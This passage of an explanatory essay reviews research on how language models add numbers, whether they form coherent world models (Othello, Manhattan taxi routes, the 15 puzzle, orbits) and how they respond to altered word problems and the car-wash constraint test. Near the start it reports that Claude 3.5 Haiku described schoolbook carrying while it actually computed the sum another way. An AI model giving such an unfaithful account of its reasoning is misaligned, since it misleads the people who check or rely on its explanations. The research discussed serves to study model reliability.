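The estimate can be quite rough, because any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum leads to the right answer. If it comes out at 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85 instead. A model that adds this way should therefore make errors of exactly 10.

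*Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, explains the method that researchers used for both this result and the Dallas question. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be artefacts of the tools. The two paths are probably real parts of the mechanism, but there may be others.

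When researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic from text in which people explain it, but had to develop its own internal method of adding. Nothing in its training requires the explanation to match that method.

The model's explanation correctly describes how to add 36 and 59, so a user could check every step without noticing that the model computed the answer differently. Anyone who relied on the explanation to predict errors would look for forgotten carries, but a more likely cause would be a rough estimate that falls on the wrong side of a boundary. The example shows that a valid explanation from a model is not enough to establish how it reached its answer, though one example from one model cannot show how often such explanations are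 wrong.

### One mechanism at two levels

The accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A neuron that forms part of a rotation code would look like a heuristic to anyone who plotted its activity on a grid of problems:

| Circle the neuron works with | Problems on which it is active | Label it would get as a heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | every other sum | remainder after division by 2 |
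| Period 5 | every fifth sum | remainder after division by 5 |
| Period 10 | sums with the same last digit | digit pattern |
| Period 100 | a broad band of neighbouring sums | range |

One of the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B could be described either as a heuristic or as part of an algorithm. On questions about hours, one of its two inputs responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron multiplies the two inputs. Nikankin and colleagues' method could describe it as a rule about remainders. Feucht and colleagues found that its output points in one direction on the circle of period 5, and that the outputs of all the neurons for that circle add up to an arrow pointing at the correct remainder. The trigonometric identity also requires multiplying a function of one number by a function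 of the other. About 17 of the 28 neurons respond to the two numbers through separate inputs on questions about months, weekdays or hours, although none does so on ordinary sums.

Two other neurons respond to whether a sum is odd or even. When both were switched off, the model gave more probability to the answers on either side of the correct one. We would expect this whether we treat the neurons as rules about parity or as the circle of period 2.

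The two views still differ in whether the rules can have gaps. A bag of unrelated rules might cover sums that leave a remainder of 1 or 2 after division by 5 but have nothing useful for a remainder of 3. If the neurons together form a complete circle, every remainder has a place on it, so the whole can be an algorithm even though each neuron alone is only a heuristic.

The evidence for a complete code is good for small sums in Llama-3.1-8B, where one set of neurons covers each circle and several tasks share it. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that neurons in three Llama models largely keep the same labels whether a problem is written in symbols, words or code, which would not happen if their rules were tied to one way of writing it. The labels are less consistent for division.

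However, some of the neurons do not fit the circles. Nikankin and colleagues labelled some by the remainder after division by 3, 7, 8, 11 or 13, and none of these numbers matches a circle whose period divides 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note that some neurons in Llama3-8B behave unlike any they saw in GPT-J. The Llama models most likely do much of their addition with a periodic code and use other rules alongside it.

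The range of numbers matters as well. GPT-J got 80.5% of additions right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study, which used numbers up to 99 and a prompt with instructions, but only 23% in Nikankin and colleagues' study, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions. GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so it may add two-digit numbers by rotation but lack a method that works for larger ones.

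### Which errors would tell the accounts apart

A rotation code makes a definite prediction about wrong answers. Suppose that a model scores each candidate by how close it is to the right position on the four circles, adding up cos(2πd/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100, where d is the distance from the right answer. For 36 + 59, with equal weight on each circle and no contribution from the linear part, the scores are:

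| Candidate answer | Distance from 95 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 85 or 105 | 10 | 3.81 |
| 75 or 115 | 20 | 3.31 |
| 93 or 97 | 2 | 1.49 |
| 94 or 96 | 1 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | 5 | −0.05 |

An error of 10 should be much more common than an error of 1, because only the circle of period 100 separates 85 from 95. GPT-J's errors fit this prediction well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the difference to a general bias toward smaller answers.

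They also tested whether GPT-J was failing to carry. That would make answers that are 10 too low especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as 6 and 9 do, but they found no significant difference. Other models may handle carries explicitly, since *Addition in Four Movements* cites studies that report attention heads for carrying in models with 7 billion parameters.

The other accounts also predict errors of 10, so these errors are not enough to establish rotation. The rough estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku would produce them, and so would a bag of heuristics with accurate rules for the last digit and broad rules for the range. A model that stored each digit separately would also make them if it got only the tens digit wrong. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) models numbers as a circle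 in base 10 but has limited causal results.

A better test is to look at which problems the model gets wrong. If it adds by rotation and places 59 slightly out of position, it should make more errors on all sums that include 59. If it has trouble reading out positions near 95, it should make more errors on 36 + 59, 40 + 55 and 47 + 48, to about the same degree, because all three equal 95. On a grid of all pairs of numbers, the errors should cluster along rows, columns and the diagonals where the sum stays the same.

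Unrelated rules with gaps should also produce isolated failures. The model might get 36 + 59 wrong but 36 + 58, 37 + 59 and 40 + 55 right, and repeat this pattern when the prompt is reworded. Nikankin and colleagues describe one such gap in a neuron that responds to most problems with an even first number but not to 226 − 68.

The known errors are at least partly regular. All three models in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study had more trouble with large numbers. If regular errors account for nearly all failures, testing a sample of problems would be enough to predict the rest. Isolated gaps would be much harder to find, because each pair of numbers would need its own test. There are 10,000 pairs for numbers from 0 to 99, and a million for numbers from 0 to 999.

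## Do models hold one coherent picture of their domain?

A board game has far too many positions, and a city far too many possible journeys, to test one by one as we can with small sums. It therefore matters even more in these domains whether a model's errors are related or isolated.

Suppose a navigation model works from one consistent map. If the map is missing a street, every route that needs that street goes wrong for the same reason, and someone who sees a few of these errors can work out which street is missing. A model might instead rely on many partial rules about which turn usually follows which. It could give excellent directions where the rules overlap but fail where they leave gaps, and seeing one failure would be little help in predicting where the next will occur.

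### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It had not simply memorised games, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

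The researchers then trained probes to read from the network's internal values whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. A probe with one extra layer was wrong about 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer, and about 26% when applied to an untrained network.

To check that the network used this information, researchers altered its internal values until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors across 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, which is good evidence that the network computed legal moves from a representation of the board.

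*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports a simpler form of the same representation. A linear probe works well if it is trained to classify a disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by its colour. Players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next, and a linear probe for colour cannot correct for this switch.

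Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, cite a 2024 LessWrong post that seems to contradict these results. The post concluded that a network trained on Othello uses a bag of heuristics instead of a coherent world model.

The findings are compatible because a coherent board can come from many narrow rules instead of one compact procedure. In Othello, a move is legal if the square is empty and an unbroken line of the opponent's discs separates it from one of the player's own. There are 960 such patterns, counting every playable square, direction and length of line, and each covers three to eight squares. A network with one narrow rule for each pattern would find every legal move in every position, as long as it represented the board correctly. Similar rules could update that representation after each move. The 2024 post is about how the network computes,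 while the earlier studies are about what information it computes and uses.

Reliability depends mainly on whether the set of rules is complete. A network with 950 of the 960 rules would fail only when a move was legal solely because of one of the ten missing rules. Ordinary tests might hardly ever reveal this gap.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board layout without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. The models had learned very similar features, so the representation is not specific to one network.

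A probe can also work out the answer by itself. Charles Jin at MIT checked for this in a model trained on simple robot-control programs, according to Communications of the ACM. He changed the meaning of the instructions to see whether the probe's readings would change to match. They did not, which suggests that the model itself was tracking the robot's position and direction.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

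A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all the columns are full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

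They propose a stricter test. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, exactly the same continuations should be possible after both:

if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(s₁) = L(s₂)

Here q(s) is the state that the sequence s leads to, and L(s) is the set of continuations that the model accepts after s. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a small threshold, usually 1%. The researchers call this test compression. A second test, called distinction, checks whether the model accepts different continuations after sequences that lead to different states.

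They applied both tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from the shortest routes between points, some from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and some from random walks:

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) |
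|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All the models made legal turns nearly every time, though the figures are rounded. For pairs of points absent from training, 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Yet when two routes led to the same intersection, the same model usually accepted different continuations for each.

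Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their method used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors by a model with a correct map would not explain the result.

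They also tested the models with detours, sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one. When each turn had a 1% chance of replacement, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, fewer than one route in ten was valid. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance per turn would affect only about a third of routes that long. The 30-point fall therefore suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the route invalid.

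The random-walk model was much more robust. Despite its low compression score and strange map, it still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced at random. Compression is a demanding test, because a model fails on a pair of sequences if it rejects just one of the 30 continuations the researchers sample. A model whose map is incoherent by this standard can still find valid routes for most journeys.

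The same pattern appears in Othello. The network that Li and colleagues trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one they trained on championship games scored 0.00. When each turn had a 10% chance of a forced random move, the first network completed 97% of games legally and the second completed 5%. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so their games show only a small part of what the rules allow.

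The championship network also learned from less data, about 112,000 games compared with 20 million for the other network. Data quantity is less likely to explain the taxi results. The model trained on routes with traffic had ten times as many examples as the shortest-path model and far more parameters, but did no better on compression. Variety in the training data seems to matter more.

Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models on puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information for a complete answer, but scored 0.21 on compression. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, scored 0.53. A model failed if its answers differed on any of five continuations, so a model whose answers agreed on about 73% of continuations would score about 0.21 if the continuations were independent. These models are now old,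 and the result is clearer evidence of inconsistent answers than of an incoherent representation.

### A solver that fails on a solved puzzle

The 15 puzzle is a grid of 16 squares with 15 numbered tiles and one gap, and the aim is to slide the tiles into order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards. Each training example listed the tiles in their starting positions, then the tiles to move, then a token marking the puzzle as solved.

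The model solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards. On 2,996 of them, its moves exactly matched those of the program that produced the training solutions. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it could not have memorised the answers.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves and tried to slide a tile that could not move. It did the same with a board that was already solved, even though it only had to output the final token. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so anyone using that probability to measure confidence would have had no warning.

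Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so probably none of the million training puzzles started from one. But every solution in the training data passes through a board one move from completion. The model almost always handled that board correctly after solving the rest of the puzzle, but it failed when a puzzle started from the same arrangement. The compression test checks for this kind of inconsistency, where a model treats the same state differently depending on how it arose.

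Bhatia's model is tiny and had only one source of data, so we can't tell from this example how often large models behave this way. But it shows that a model can solve hard problems and still fail easy ones. A person who can solve any scrambled board can also recognise a finished one, so testers may assume the same of a model without checking.

### From orbits to forces

A model's picture of a domain may be good enough for its original task but not for another. Kepler could predict the paths of planets very accurately from geometric patterns. Newton's laws explained those paths and also gave the forces between bodies. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's laws.

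They trained the network on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then used what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalises from a small amount of new information. They fine-tuned copies of the network on many small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the state of the system: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that organised its knowledge around the state should give similar answers for similar states. This one often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

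The researchers also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They then used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law implied by the network's predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the result was

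F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. Five samples produced five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true state, the same search recovered the correct law from its predictions.

The five odd formulas show that the network had not learned Newton's law, but they are weak evidence that it had learned five other laws. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are poor, it may fit different errors in each sample.

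The researchers included two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data because a planet's own mass had no effect on its orbit in these simulations, which could have made the test unfair. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it failed too. The more important limitation is that a network can predict an orbit without knowing the force. The network may have learned something like Kepler's geometry, which is a coherent picture but not the one the researchers were looking for.

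A version of the probe for Othello measured how consistently a network gave the same answer for the same board on a new task, with 1 as the best score. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708, so training on the game had not made the network any more likely to use the board in a new task.

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier Othello network's compression score of 0.98. Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. When they fine-tuned one to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Yet two boards with the same legal moves now can allow different ones later, so a network that stays accurate through a whole game must retain more than which moves are currently legal. It may have this information but not readily use it on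 a new task. The networks in the 2025 study may also have learned the game less well, since the paper reports that about 90% of their top predictions were legal.

### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose a general reason why a network might do its task perfectly but have a poor basis for further learning. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that the usual way of training a network, towards a fixed objective, tends to produce representations that are fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected versions of one concept, such as addition, and uses them in different contexts. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the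 leaves in the background.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network receives the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they found interesting and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them. One of the Picbreeder networks draws a skull. The researchers took a network with the same structure, gave it random parameters and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce that skull, and the two pictures look identical.

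The networks are very different inside. The evolved one represents the skull as symmetrical from an early layer, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained one shows no such symmetry before its output layer. Changing one parameter in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changes in the trained network distort the whole picture. The researchers found the same contrast in two other pictures, and the trained network still looked disorganised when they divided up its internal values another way.

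*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the two skull networks as equivalent in their observed outputs but different when someone intervenes on them. No test of the outputs could tell the networks apart, so the difference does not affect reliability as long as the network only has to draw that skull. It matters when someone wants to adapt the network, or when the network receives inputs that its training did not cover.

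The result may not extend to language models, because the skull network saw every pixel in training and so lost nothing by handling the two halves separately. A language model trained on varied text can often reduce its loss by using one mechanism in many contexts. The evolved network also had an unusual advantage, because people had repeatedly selected images whose variations looked interesting. The comparison shows that ordinary training can fail to produce an orderly representation, but not how often this happens. Kumar and colleagues say that gradient descent need not always produce disorderly representations.

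Their first example from a language model is GPT-3, which correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They conclude that it used different procedures for the two questions. That is possible, but a shared procedure could make the same error if the animal question gave it a slightly different input. The example also covers only one pair of questions and a model from 2020.

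Llama-3.1-8B uses certain neurons both for sums and for questions about months and hours. This is direct evidence against a fractured concept of addition, at least for small numbers. Kumar and colleagues argue that fractures may remain in larger models even after visible errors disappear. If so, better test scores cannot rule out fractures, and researchers need to look for shared mechanisms inside the models.

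### What would settle the question for large models

In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, models play small interactive games without instructions, so they have to form a picture of an unfamiliar domain as they go. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%. Most often, the models noticed the effects of single actions but did not combine them. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by the sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before dipping it.

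Failures by two models do not establish a limit for language models in general. A high score would not show that a model has a coherent picture of a game either, because it could win without one.

The J-space swaps in Claude models are better evidence of a shared representation, because one swap could change several answers about a country. But the swaps often failed, and they tested single concepts rather than the state of a whole domain.

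A better experiment would combine methods that researchers have mostly used separately. Researchers could give a large model many sequences of warehouse deliveries and shipments that lead to the same final stock, and ask the same questions after each one. They could then find the model's representation of the number of chairs in stock, change it from 12 to 9, and ask how many chairs are left, whether an order for 10 can go out and how much shelf space is free. If the model has one coherent picture of the warehouse, all three answers should change and answers about tables should not, but if it uses separate rules for each kind of question, only some of the three would change.

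Large models will probably fall somewhere in between, so it would be useful to measure what share of dependent answers change together. Researchers should check whether models with a higher share make fewer errors on unfamiliar questions, and whether the remaining errors have common causes. Training some models on routine data and others on the same amount of deliberately varied data would show whether variety makes a model's picture of its domain more coherent, as the taxi and Othello results suggest.

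## Do errors on altered questions show narrow reasoning?

Researchers need access to a model's internal values to check whether it has one coherent picture of a warehouse. With many commercial models they can see only the answers, so they alter the question and check whether the answer changes. They can alter a detail that should not affect the answer, such as the name of the shopper in a word problem, or one that should, such as how much the shopper buys.

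Good evidence needs both tests in which the answer should stay the same and tests in which it should change. A program that answers "yes" to everything passes any test of the first kind, and one that changes its answer whenever the wording changes passes any test of the second. The altered questions must also be as clear as the originals and no harder, and much of the dispute over these experiments is about whether they were.

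### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed the rules. They describe a task as a function that turns a question into an answer under background conditions, which for addition include the number base. In base 10, 45 + 37 is 82. In base 9, 5 + 7 makes one nine and three ones, so you write 3, carry 1, and get 83. Adding the columns and carrying works the same way in both bases. A model that has learned this procedure in a general form should do about equally well in either base, while a model whose method only fits base 10 should do worse in base 9.

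Other tasks involved a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords for a guitar with retuned strings. The researchers also asked an easier question about each new rule, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that the model understood it.

Early 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 generally did much worse under the altered rules, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models still beat guessing on most tasks. GPT-4 usually passed the easier questions, so misunderstanding the rules does not explain most of its errors. Giving it up to 16 worked examples of two-digit addition narrowed the gap, but the gap remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16.

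The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. This looks like an effect of practice. In a separate analysis of logic problems, the models were right more often when more of the premises were true in the real world, although the truth of the premises doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from them.

The altered tasks may be slightly harder in themselves. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but such small differences can hardly explain a fall in accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

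It is less clear what the fall shows. A pocket calculator that only works in base 10 would get many base-9 sums wrong, yet it has an algorithm for addition and is reliable in normal use. The number circles of period 10 that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J would have the same limitation. Tests with altered rules measure how well a method transfers to new tasks, and a method that transfers badly can still work on every case of the task the model learned.

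Wu and colleagues think that models have both general skills and memorised patterns, because higher scores under the usual rules mostly went with higher scores under the altered ones.

### New numbers in old word problems

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths word problems. Its questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates and filled each template with 50 sets of names and numbers. They tested 25 models, including GPT-4o and many small open ones.

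Scores varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and by about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was near the top of the range of scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. In another test, GSM-NoOp, the researchers added a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, and performance dropped by up to 65%. They suggest that language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. But GPT-4o and Llama3-8B lost almost nothing when only the names and numbers changed.

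ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* raises several statistical objections. Some variation between sets is bound to occur by chance. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, the variance of its number of right answers is

N × p × (1 − p)

Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new versions, so its scores on sets of 100 questions should have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 17 points apart, so chance alone could explain the observed gap of 15 points.

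The new questions could also contain larger numbers. One original problem is about 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500. The post estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three sums in this problem correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. Across all the problems, the model's accuracy dropped by 5.9 points. If other templates have the same fault, arithmetic errors could explain a good part of that drop. In the post's separate tests of each model, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

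*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change. The paper also confirmed that the new versions contained larger numbers overall, and after accounting for this, the change remained significant in only four of the eight.

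They also found signs that the causes differed between models. The drop in Phi-2 disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. The drop in Gemma-2b disappeared when the prompt made the model list the given quantities first. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they could find no explanation other than patterns learned from training data.

These objections weaken the original claim but do not show that most models had no drop. A score of 80% on 100 original questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a real drop of 3 or 4 points would often go unnoticed. If no model had really changed, about one test in 20 should have come out significant by chance, not eight. Some of the small models of 2024 probably depended on familiar wording or numbers. The results are poor evidence about language models in general, and Długosz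 and colleagues included no recent ones.

### When an extra clause is ambiguous

The statistical objections do not explain the GSM-NoOp results. An ICLR Blogposts analysis found a significant drop for every model, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. It is still unclear whether the added clauses were really irrelevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, tests GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a new version of the test. The original GSM-NoOp questions are not public, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses, which gave them 945 usable questions. They then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each clause was irrelevant. It accepted a remark that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls, which doesn't change any of the counts. It rejected a remark that some goods had cost €12 each last month, because a reader could think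 this was the price to use.

With all the clauses included, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original paper. On the 117 questions whose clauses GPT-5.5 accepted, accuracy fell by only 0 to 2 points, which could easily be chance. GPT-4o had lost 32 points in 2024, so progress in newer models cannot fully explain the small drop. Many of the errors seem to have come from models making a reasonable guess about why the question mentioned an extra number.

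The filter may be unreliable. GPT-5.5 accepted only 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, accepted 36%, and the two agreed only weakly. The filter might also remove the questions that reveal a weakness, because one language model might call a clause ambiguous for the same reason that another gets the question wrong. Human judges would be a better check. Even so, the remaining questions include plausible distractions, and 117 questions are enough to rule out a drop of 30 points, but not a drop of 3 points.

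### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models. On a single attempt, 42 recommended walking, and only five models answered correctly ten times out of ten.

The question contains a cue, the short distance, and an unstated constraint, that the car has to be at the car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied how the two combine. They measured the preference of seven open models with the score

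s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive", and a score of 2.3 means that "walk" is ten times as probable. The researchers measured the score immediately after the question, before the model could write anything. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the sensible answer does depend on distance.

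A model that understood the constraint would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. A model that used only the distance would treat the car wash and the coffee shop alike. The results were in between:

| Model | Score at 10 m, car wash | Score at 10 m, coffee shop | First prefers driving to the car wash at | First prefers driving to the coffee shop at | Correlation between the two curves |
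|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +12.8 | +26.7 | 1 km | 10 km | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.0 | +13.8 | 200 m | 1 km | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | +11.8 | +17.8 | 500 m | 3 km | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.9 | +8.4 | 2 km | 5 km | 0.96 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.4 | +6.1 | 1 km | 3 km | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.7 | +4.6 | 3 km | not within 100 km | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | +0.9 | 10 m | 500 m | 0.92 |

The goal lowered the curve by between 2.0 and 10.1 on average, depending on the model. But as Li and colleagues put it, the goal only shifted the decision. It should have made the models choose driving at every distance, yet Qwen3-32B, for example, still preferred walking to the car wash at 1 km and switched to driving at 2 km.

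GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six wordings of the original question, with the car wash 100 metres away. Its curve still fell with distance much as the other models' curves did, but it was low enough to stay below zero, where driving is preferred. Li and colleagues therefore group it with the other models. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the six models that changed their answer as the distance grew, because a slope is not an error in itself. Anyone would be surer about driving to a car wash 50 km away than to one 50 metres away, and any two curves that fall with distance will correlate strongly.

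The researchers also replaced either the phrase about the distance or the one about the goal. Replacing the distance phrase usually changed the score more than replacing the goal phrase, but the ratio between the two effects ranged from 0.5 to 38, depending on the model and the replacement. The first version of the paper presented ratios of 8.7 to 38 as a main finding, while the latest version treats the ratios only as a rough ranking.

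Models sometimes follow the constraint rather than the cue. When asked how to get a heavy purchase home, four of six models chose the workable option at every distance.

A model's answer can be marked wrong because the question is flawed. In another of the test questions, someone with a flat tyre needs a new one from a shop 80 metres away, and Li and colleagues count driving as correct. Yet elsewhere in the paper they give driving on a flat tyre as an example of an action that is not possible. A model that recommends walking may therefore have understood the situation.

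### From one question to 500

To test whether the problem goes beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts and gave them to 14 models, with ten attempts each. The prompts pair a tempting cue, such as a short distance, a low price or a quick method, with one of five kinds of hidden constraint, such as an object that has to be present or a shop that may not offer the service. The set includes 142 prompts in which a constraint applies and 141 rewritten ones in which it does not. In one rewritten prompt, the person only wants to collect a gift card from the car wash, so walking is the better choice.

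The models were right 84.2% of the time when a constraint applied. They did worst when the constraint was that something had to be present, at 61.5%, compared with 82 to 93% for the other four kinds. In 19 scenarios written with cues of different strengths, accuracy fell from 84.3% with a weak cue to 70.0% with a strong one, as it would if the cue competed with the constraint.

Average accuracy was lower on the rewritten prompts, at 73.9%. Llama 4 Scout scored 80.8% when a constraint applied but only 51.9% when none did. It seems to have got many of its right answers by favouring the more cumbersome option, whether or not a constraint required it.

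But the rewritten prompts differed in length from the originals by about ten words on average, so something other than the constraint might have changed the answers. Another language model graded the answers, and it could see a description of the constraint. Li and colleagues use these prompts only to show that the problem is widespread, and base their main comparison on a more carefully constructed set.

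### One hundred matched pairs

That set has 100 scenarios, each with an active version, in which the constraint applies, and a removed version, in which a small edit lifts it. The versions differ in length by at most two words. For example, someone might go to a tyre shop across the street to have new tyres fitted, which requires the car, or to compare tyre prices, which does not. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of five human raters chose one action in the active version and at least four of five chose the other in the removed version. Ten models then chose between the two actions, seven times for each version.

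Let pA be the share of answers that choose the action the constraint calls for, such as driving, when the constraint applies. Let pR be the share that choose the same action when it does not. Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = pA − pR

A model's accuracy on the removed versions is 1 − pR, so its average accuracy over both versions, which Li and colleagues call SBA, is

SBA = (1 + S) / 2

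A model that always recommends driving has pA = 1 and pR = 1. It gets every active version right, but its selectivity is 0 and its SBA is 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. A test with only active versions overstates a model's ability by

pA − SBA = (pA + pR − 1) / 2

GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action in 92% of its answers to active versions and in 31% of its answers to removed ones. Its selectivity is therefore 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61, and its SBA is (1 + 0.61) / 2 = 0.805. Someone who tested it only on active versions would overstate its accuracy by about 11 points. The unrounded figures allow a comparison with three other models and the human raters:

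| | pA | pR | S | SBA | pA − SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 | 0.055 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.934 | 0.032 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.092 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 | 0.111 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 | 0.099 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would rank first among the ten models on a test with only active versions, but it ranks fourth by SBA. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the constrained action in both versions, so its right answers there are not evidence that it noticed the constraint. But it chose correctly in both versions of the other 81, which a fixed preference for one kind of action could not produce.

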